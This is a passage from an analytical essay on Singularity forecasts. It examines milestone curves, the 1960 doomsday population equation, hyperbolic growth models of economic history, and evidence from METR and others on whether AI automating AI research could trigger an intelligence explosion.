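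After adding AI, Modis expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. On his new curve, milestones are always at least about 26 years apart. Most of the earlier lists had stopped before the 20th century, so he added others, including 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. ChatGPT was trained on human writing, so its list is likely to favor recent events, as people do.

Modis expects the complexity of human society to rise and then fall, and he supports this with a comparison to cream stirred into coffee. The separate layers and the final mixture are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complex. However, coffee settles because nothing keeps stirring it, whereas sunlight constantly supplies the Earth with energy. Even if complexity must fall one day, the comparison gives no reason to expect the peak now.

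After someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list, he wondered in 2012 whether people a thousand years from now would remember even the internet, and wrote that forgetting could explain the whole exponential pattern. In 2025, he replied that the most important events are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgotten events, but it doesn't address the opposite worry that we overrate recent events, which matter most to his forecasts.

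### Modis's ceilings for the internet

Forecasters can go as wrong with an S-curve as with an exponential curve if they put the ceiling in the wrong place. In 2012, Modis wrote that the "Internet rush" had ended. He said Internet use had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent of the population in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. He expected use in the rest of the world to grow from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years.

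ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts internet use in Europe and the Americas between 88 and 93 percent. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world, are online. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the European Union, about 73 percent of everyone else would be online, more than twice Modis's ceiling. In low-income countries, internet use has reached 32 percent.

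Modis expected the rest of the world to pass 33 percent eventually. He predicted roughly a decade of slow growth, followed by a new S-curve. But if a new curve can begin whenever growth passes the old ceiling, the ceiling is of little use for predicting how far growth will go. Kurzweil also thinks that exponential growth consists of one S-curve after another, so he and Modis disagree mainly about when the series ends.

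Modis made a similar mistake about computer chips. He expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's 2012 Poulson chip had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's 2021 M1 Max had 57 billion, about 18 times as many, although it also includes a graphics processor.

### Choosing which changes count

Some critics doubt that technology has accelerated at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, plastics and computers. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, says the main new technologies of his own lifetime are information technology and the contraceptive pill.

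His comparison is also selective. Readers responded with long lists of what he had left out, including GPS, medical scanners and container shipping. He was about 52 when he wrote the article, so he compared part of one life with the whole of another. Child mortality is better evidence than a list of inventions, but it cannot fall below zero. If 20 in 100 children die, an 80 percent reduction saves 16 of them. A second 80 percent reduction saves only about three more, so progress will seem to slow even if mortality keeps falling by the same percentage.

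The example of Nordmann's grandmother still counts against the doubling claim. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, the years from 2000 to 2014 brought as much progress as the 20th century. For that to be true, smartphones and the other new technologies of those 14 years would have to matter as much as airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear energy and the computer combined.

Before Kurzweil's book appeared, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted his curves. A pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo program, the space shuttle and a series of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was coming to an end. Lanier also imagined dinosaurs extending the trend in their own size and predicting that their descendants would touch the moon.

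Lanier's best example comes from his childhood. A chart of expanding moral concern could include American independence (1776), the Civil War (1861), women's suffrage (1920), the civil rights movement (1955) and the protests against the Vietnam War (1965). With these dates, the gaps are 85, 59, 35 and 10 years. Lanier remembers the feeling in about 1969 that a singularity was coming, and how depressed people were when it didn't come. The events were real and the gaps did shrink, but the pattern was useless for predicting what came next.

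Lanier's objection applies to lists of milestones much more than to measured quantities. Engineers can track the cost of a calculation without deciding whether the printing press matters more than the steam engine. Population and economic output can also be tracked without ranking inventions, and some researchers have fitted curves to them that reach infinity on a particular date.

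## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

The best known of these curves is from *Doomsday*, in which Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). But the curve matched world population for more than 30 years after the paper appeared, and some economists still use equations of the same kind.

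### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays the same. If N is the size of a population, dN/dt its increase per year and a its growth rate,

dN/dt = aN, so N = N₀ × e^(at)

where N₀ is the starting size. The population doubles every 0.693/a years. At 2 percent a year that takes about 35 years, whether there are a thousand people or a billion, and the population is finite on every date.

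Growth is hyperbolic if the growth rate rises with the size of the population. In the simplest case, the growth rate is aN instead of a:

dN/dt = aN².

The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N, which falls by the same amount, a, every year. A number that keeps falling by the same amount must reach zero, and as 1/N reaches zero, N becomes infinite. If t₀ is the date when this happens,

N = 1 / (a × (t₀ − t)).

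The population doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. With 1,000 years left, the next three doublings take 500, 250 and 125 years. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take only 1,000 years.

Two population figures are enough to get a date close to von Foerster's. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives world population as 900 million in 1800 and 3.02 billion in 1960. If N is the population in billions, 1/N fell from 1.111 to 0.331, or by about 0.0049 a year. At that pace, 1/N would reach zero, and N would become infinite, 68 years after 1960, in 2028.

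### The doomsday paper

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then protect its members better and grow faster. They assumed that the growth rate rises in proportion to N^(1/k), which leads to

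N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

If k is 1, this is the simple hyperbola above. The best fit to 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, was t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. The typical error was about 7 percent.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but its margin of error, five and a half years either way, is far too wide to identify a specific day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke.

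We can check the formula against later estimates. In 1900, 126.87 years remained until the formula's infinity date, so it gives a population of 1.79 × 10¹¹ divided by 126.87^0.99, or about 1.48 billion. The estimates below come from Kremer up to 1990 and from the United Nations after that.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
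| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

From 1800 to 1990, the formula is between 6 and 9 percent too low in each row, which is impressive for an equation with three adjustable numbers. It does much worse for the year 1, where it gives 95 million. Kremer lists four estimates for around that time, ranging from 133 to 300 million.

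### How population left the curve

Writers who say that population left the curve around 1960 are referring to the growth rate, and those who say it did so in the 1990s are referring to the total. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only 1.6 percent. In the 1970s the two rates were almost the same. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8 percent a year and the formula required 2.4 percent. Because the real population had started out above the curve, it did not fall below it until the mid-1990s.

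The formula failed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) describes an analysis suggesting that fertility has probably fallen below the level that would keep the population constant in the long run. The formula would have failed soon anyway, because from about May 2025 it required the population to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

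Von Foerster and colleagues had called for something like this fall in the birth rate. Their paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady, which they calculated would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its purpose was to show that a fixed curve is hopeless for this kind of forecast and to urge people to limit population growth themselves. The birth rate did roughly halve, though mostly through the separate decisions of millions of families rather than a single mechanism.

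*End of the world in 2026?*, a short introduction to the mathematics, attributes the model's failure to its lack of a resource limit. A resource limit would be a natural correction for fruit flies, but human birth rates fell while people were becoming richer and better fed. The page's more useful criticism is that a curve with doomsday in 2100, and k raised to 1.17, also looks like a reasonable fit. A good fit by eye is therefore weak evidence for a particular date, since curves with dates more than 70 years apart can both look right.

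### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer, an economist, gave an explanation for the curve. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, so a better plough design can help a million farmers as easily as ten. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.

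He also assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology made populations larger, not richer. When a new crop raised incomes above subsistence, families grew until incomes fell back. Population therefore grew in step with technology, and technology grew faster as population rose. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation.

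Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In his main calculation, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Growth was already speeding up before industrialization, averaging 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073 percent from then until 1600.

His second test used the rising seas that separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island at the end of the last ice age. If more people have more ideas, larger regions, which started with more people, should have developed faster.

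| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the four inhabited regions in the same order by technology as by land area, and puts the probability of this match occurring by chance at 1 in 24. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

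This supports the idea that population matters, but five regions make a small sample. Larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if larger populations didn't produce more ideas. The ranking also fits the idea better than the sizes of the differences do. When Kremer adjusted his equation to match the Old World, it gave the Americas about 0.056 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimate in the table.

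Kremer's equations also treat all technology as a single quantity, which assumes much of premise 2. A violin adds almost nothing to that quantity because, unlike a plough, it doesn't help feed more people. Evidence that total technology grew faster and faster is therefore not evidence that every line of technology helped.

### Separate eras or one smooth curve

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that growth has sped up, but thinks it did so in a few jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he described two million years of world economic output as a series of exponential eras, three in his preferred version. The growth rate is steady within an era, until a faster way of growing becomes large enough to dominate the economy.

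| Era | Time for output to double | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three.

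Each of these eras grew more than 100 times faster than the one before. If that happened again, the economy would double every one to three weeks, or within days according to the abstract of another version of Hanson's paper. But he had only two or three earlier transitions to learn from, and some of the results already look wrong. If the industrial era had lasted as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, the next era would have begun by 1996. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he expected this to shorten toward 6.3 years. Output then took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

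Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, kept the smooth curve and added random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is world output, s and B set the strength of the feedback, and δ covers steady gains and losses such as wear on machines. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above zero, it is hyperbolic. Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the feedback term about 46 percent larger. The median year for output to become infinite was 2047, and the probability that it never would was about 10⁻⁶⁹.

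That tiny probability assumes that the equation holds forever, which Roodman does not believe. He points out that energy from the sun and the Earth's interior limits what the economy can produce. When he let growth use up natural resources in a related model, output shot up and then fell to zero. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests.

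The equation also fits recent history poorly. Output in the 19th century was higher than it predicts, and since 1960 growth has not sped up as much as it predicts. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted year for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. The same method gave 2175 when applied to population alone, and a date before 6600 BC when applied to income per person.

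Growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity on any date. Roodman mentions a model by the economist Ronald Lee in which the *logarithm* of population can grow exponentially. The doubling time then keeps shrinking, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but the population is always finite.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

All of these models rely on population estimates from before anyone counted the world's people. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the ancient estimates are too unreliable to show whether growth followed a smooth curve or came in a few jumps.

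The data sets are also less independent than they look. Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from one atlas of population history, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes, and Hanson used DeLong's results. Hanson explains that DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth rates, so the early output figures are largely derived from population figures.

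Kremer answers part of this worry well by pointing out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date will look too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. Roodman also tested for a consistent bias by making the earliest figures about 2.7 times larger or smaller and changing later ones less. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test stretches the whole curve smoothly, so it does not address Garfinkel's concern about jumps.

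We can be sure that population growth has accelerated, even without ancient data. A population that started with two people and grew by only 0.1 percent a year would pass 8 billion after about 22,000 years. Our species is some 300,000 years old, so its average growth rate must have been far lower than that. In the 1960s, the population grew by about 2 percent a year.

The date is much less secure. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, who ruled around 800, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years with their formula and the evidence of his time. Applying the simple hyperbola to Kremer's population estimates for the years 1 and 800 gives a date of about 3500. Starting from 1000 BC instead gives about 1330. A population curve does not automatically give the date on which it is drawn, as Kurzweil's milestone chart does, but for most of history it would not have reliably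 given a date in the 21st century either.

### When feedback explodes and when it fades

Whether technology can drive its own growth to infinity depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Charles Jones, the economist who compared inventions to recipes, proposed an *idea-production equation* in 1992:

dA/dt = g × R × A^φ

In the equation dA/dt = g × R × A^φ, A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and g is how productive each one is. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search for new technology. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g × R / A^(1 − φ).

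If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is less than 1, the growth rate falls toward zero with a fixed number of researchers. Each time technology doubles, it takes 2^(1 − φ) times as many researchers to keep the rate constant. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at a rate of n/(1 − φ).

Suppose that better technology also leads to more researchers, as it did in Kremer's account when better farming fed more people. Growth then speeds up if each doubling of technology adds more researchers than are needed to complete the next doubling in the same time. In this example, the first doubling takes ten years and φ is 0, so the number of researchers must double each time technology does to keep growth steady.

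| Researchers after each doubling | Length of successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 10, 6.7, 4.4 years and so on | Infinite after 30 years |
| 2 times as many | 10, 10, 10 years and so on | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 10, 13.3, 17.8 years and so on | Growth fades |

Kremer's loop was very strong by this standard. In his model, extra people share the same land, which lowers income per person. If land accounts for a third of output, a doubling of technology lets population rise eightfold before income per person falls back to its old level. Growth would then have been hyperbolic even if each doubling of technology made further progress several times harder.

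Progress has become harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by its number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

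These findings are strong evidence that φ is below 1, but they do not rule out an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so the 18-fold increase comes to only about 14 percent more researchers per doubling. If each doubling allowed machines to add more than 14 percent to the research effort, progress in chips would speed up. An explosion across the whole economy would be much harder to reach, because the figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply that after productivity doubles, it takes roughly eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

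The results of a newer study are more pessimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested whether productivity across countries and periods rises by a constant percentage, as usually assumed, or by a constant amount. If it rises by a constant amount, for example from 100 to 102 to 104, growth slows from 2 percent to 1 percent by the time productivity reaches 200. The study found strong evidence for the constant amount, which also fitted professional forecasts better. If this is right, and the number of researchers rose over the same period, φ must be below zero. That would still not settle what happens if the supply of researchers can grow much faster than it has in the past.

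### If machines did the research

Kremer's loop broke because extra wealth no longer led to extra inventors. For thousands of years, more output had meant more food, more people and more ideas. In the 20th century, richer families had fewer children, and the world spent its extra output on other things. Machines such as tractors could replace many farm workers, but not inventors. Governments could move a larger share of people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. On this account, the world left the growth equations' path to a singularity in about 1960, when population growth stopped speeding up.

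Machines that can do research could restore the missing link between higher output and more researchers. Companies could spend their income on more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output and pay for still more machines. The machines would not have to be cleverer than people, as long as companies could keep adding them. Companies also would not have to wait 20 years for each new researcher to grow up.

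Automating research could plausibly bring back hyperbolic growth, but machines would have to do nearly all of the work, since any part left to people would limit the speed-up. Each improvement would also have to lead to enough new research to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Some research depends on steps that extra thinking cannot speed up much, such as building a chip factory or following patients in a drug trial. AI systems already do part of AI research, so people can begin to test these conditions in that field before they hold for the whole economy.

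Fitting a hyperbola to today's AI statistics is a poor way to predict the date of a Singularity. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a satirical blog post from February 2026, tried this with five measures. For four of them, a straight line fitted better than any curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Only the fifth, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, gave a date, which was in 2034.

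The post misreads its data when it concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people get excited faster and faster. One measure was a test score, which cannot rise above 100 percent. Another was the amount of AI text a dollar buys, put on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Even a constant rate of improvement could take machines past people, as in Sandberg's linear takeover.

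## Whether the end would be a single event

Premise 5 holds that if machines take over research and growth speeds up again, the changes that follow will form a single event, but they might not. For the Singularity to be one event, the same threshold would have to apply to every field, people would have to be able to date it at least roughly, and life after it would have to differ in kind from life before.

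Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right meets all of these conditions. It happened at five in the morning on 3 September 1967, on every public road, and replaced one rule with its opposite. Electrification changed people's lives far more, but it had no single date. About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, but most farms didn't get it until the 1940s. An event's date can be a little blurred. Some historians date the start of the Second World War to 1937 in China, and others to 1939 in Poland. But if upheavals in medicine, law and energy came fifty years apart, it would be odd to call them one event.

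### A horizon instead of a date

Kurzweil is the best-known source of a date for the Singularity, but in his 2006 reply to Kelly he agreed that it "is not a discrete event". He said he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, rather than a point of infinite density. He added that seeing past the historical horizon is difficult but not impossible, and that people can still say meaningful things about the world beyond it.

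This kind of horizon cannot serve as a threshold, because it moves. People in 1800 could not have foreseen the world of 1900, nor people in 1900 the world of 2000, but nobody crossed a boundary in between. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is instead based on a projection of machine intelligence. In his 2005 book, he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. If that power doubled every year, it would be half a billion times as great in 2044 and two billion times as great in 2046. The changes could be enormous, but 2045 is only the year when steady growth reaches the round number of one billion.

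In his essay in The Technium, Kelly further argues that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it. His example is language. He retells a friend's joke in which someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago announces that the group is talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Children could presumably always communicate with their parents, so nobody lived through the day language began. Kelly also reports that the technology investor Esther Dyson likened the Singularity to waking up, because dreamers don't know that they could wake but afterwards understand what happened.

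Language is a good example of a huge change without a date, but it may be a poor guide to AI. It probably developed over many thousands of years, so no speaker could remember a time before it, whereas anyone over the age of ten today can remember when computers could not hold a decent conversation. People have also recognised a transition partway through. By the 1830s, when most of the world had no factories, French writers were already comparing Britain's industrial changes to a revolution. Kelly's argument is also compatible with a single event that only later historians can date, though it does give us a reason to distrust announcements made during the transition, such as Altman's in July 2026.

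### Several singularities

Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas asked in the title of a 2011 paper how many singularities are near. The AI entrepreneur Daniel Hulme listed seven in an interview with AI Magazine (2026): social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical. The social one comes when people cure death, the technological one when they build an intelligence a million times more powerful than a human mind, and the ethical one when machines become conscious and deserve moral consideration. Chace, in *Two Singularities*, adds an economic singularity to the usual technological one. He doubts that capitalism and liberal democracy would keep working once machines had taken over most jobs, and finds it hard to see what could replace them. According to Mindplex, Singularity University, a Californian training company, uses the term so broadly that even the replacement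 of film by digital photography counts as a singularity.

These events could come in almost any order. Stopping ageing does not require conscious machines, and building a conscious machine might not advance medicine. Chace's economic singularity requires only machines that do most jobs more cheaply than people, which is much less than superintelligence. If Hulme's seven events arrived decades apart, premise 5 would be false even if all his forecasts came true.

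A defender of premise 5 can answer that one of the seven would cause the rest. A machine a million times more powerful than a human mind might cure ageing and upend the economy within a few years. On that view, the single event is the machine's appearance, and premise 5 depends on whether that would be sudden.

### What an intelligence explosion requires

The best argument for a sudden appearance is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one. His argument rests on four assumptions.

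1. Machines can become at least as good at AI research as the best people.
2. A mind at that level can build a better one, which can do the same again.
3. Each improvement adds enough research ability to make the next one come at least as quickly, even though good ideas get harder to find.
4. The other things that the work needs, such as chips, electricity and time for experiments, do not hold it to its old pace.

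Whether all technology shares a common origin is no evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. If archaeologists proved that metalworking and toolmaking grew out of unconnected traditions, all four of these possibilities would be exactly as likely as they are today. Even if every technology descended from the first sharpened stone, an intelligence explosion could still fail because a chip factory takes years to build.

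Kelly questions the second assumption. He points out that a chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but cannot make a mind cleverer than its own. He sorts minds into three types. A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot build even its own equal. A Type 2 mind can build its equal but nothing much smarter. A Type 3 mind can build a smarter mind that can build a still smarter one. Kelly thinks humans could be Type 1, though we assume we are Type 3.

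This was a fair doubt in 2006, but it now looks weaker. Thousands of researchers work on each generation of AI with help from the previous generation, so nobody has to design a superior mind alone. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but did not operate fully autonomously in any part of it. These estimates are rough because they use ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share also cannot keep growing like this, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. Even at that level, whether research sped up without limit would depend on the third and fourth assumptions.

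An intelligence explosion would count as a single event only if skill at AI research carried over to everything else. A machine that was brilliant at improving AI but mediocre at farming and diplomacy would transform one industry first.

### Fast and slow versions

Hardly anyone in the field now doubts that AI will do more of the work of building AI, but people disagree about how quickly the effects will build up. In a fast version, each gain shortens the wait for the next one, and decades of progress fit into months. In a slow version, a gain in one part of the work has to wait for the other parts to catch up, so the process takes many years.

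The strongest recent evidence for a fast version comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had unusual access to internal data at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing research, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

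Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. In her account, AI capability is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows as before, all the extra progress has to come from software. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from software and m the factor by which software progress must speed up. Overall progress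 doubles when

s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = (1 + s) / s.

Software has to improve three times as fast if it normally supplies half of the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds.

Finding better software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling output with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. She puts the increase in labour needed to double overall progress at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate.

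Under the same formula, and ignoring that easy ideas run out, a hundredfold increase in labour would make software improve ten times as fast. If software supplies half of normal progress, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. The speedup has no ceiling, because in this formula more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments.

Other formulas do have a ceiling. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has analysed what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on such work and cannot speed it up, they could produce at most twice as much, even if AI made coding instantaneous. This limit is probably too strict, since a researcher with unlimited code can run tests that need less compute or choose experiments more carefully. But nobody has observed research with a hundred times the labour and the same number of chips, so the choice between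 the two formulas is partly a guess.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project lean toward the fast version. In 2025 they published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Their forecast moved this far in three months, so it is very sensitive to new evidence, in this case a report whose main evidence is hidden.

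### What the measurements show

METR's other main measure is the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

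A constant doubling time does not produce a threshold. The table extends the trend from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Length of task | Working hours | Months until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 170 | About 10 |
| One year | 2,000 | About 22 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | About 42 |

A forecaster could pick any of these lengths as the point at which AI becomes a superhuman researcher, and the choice moves the date by more than two years. Errors in measuring the horizon matter much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would move each date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

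A hyperbola would reach infinity on a definite date, but METR found that an exponential curve was a much better fit for the length of tasks that AI models released from 2019 to March 2025 could complete. That length was then doubling about every seven months, and the doubling time has since fallen to 3.6 months. A hyperbola would produce shrinking doubling times, but one drop fits equally well with a single move from a slower exponential to a faster one, like the jumps between Hanson's economic eras. METR also changed the tasks between the two estimates.

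*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. The improvement from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour one may be larger or smaller than the improvement from 20 hours to 40. This makes it very hard to say whether AI itself, as opposed to a score, is improving exponentially. It is less of a problem for dating a threshold afterwards, because to say when AI first outperformed the best human researchers, we only need to know which of the two was better.

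Figures from inside companies look much less dramatic than the benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. In one comparison, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. Naam generally measures horizons at an 80 percent success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. He acknowledges the objections that some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies.

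OpenAI's latest report also gives higher figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents that completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This does not contradict Naam, because an agent can finish nearly half of the long tasks and still fail too many of the short ones to do them unsupervised.

Naam's figure for Google is about nine minutes, even lower than the 12 minutes for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

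More research activity also may not speed up progress by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments than before. The company did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

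METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, while Naam's figures suggest that staff at OpenAI and Google can rely on AI only for short tasks. These are different measures, so the companies may differ less than the figures suggest. But if AI's usefulness is uneven even within AI research, we should not expect it to transform every other field at the same time.

### Mathematics, medicine and the economy

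AI's abilities already differ greatly from one field to another. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in one field is 1,000 times as long as in another, and both double every 3.6 months, the second field needs ten doublings, or about three years, to reach the first field's current level. If its horizon doubled only once a year, it would need ten years.

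Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies train models by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but poorly when success is hard to define or slow to appear. Results also varied within OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

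Even if AI produces good ideas in every field, some fields may advance more slowly than others because their ideas take longer to test. Suppose researchers spend five years finding a drug and seven years testing it on patients. If AI cut the search to a month, the whole process would still take just over seven years. A computer can test a short program in seconds, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a drug is safe to take for five years.

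A Singularity in every aspect of human life would also have to change what people produce and buy. METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore does not mean that AI can do those jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because companies and public institutions are slow to reorganise around a new technology.

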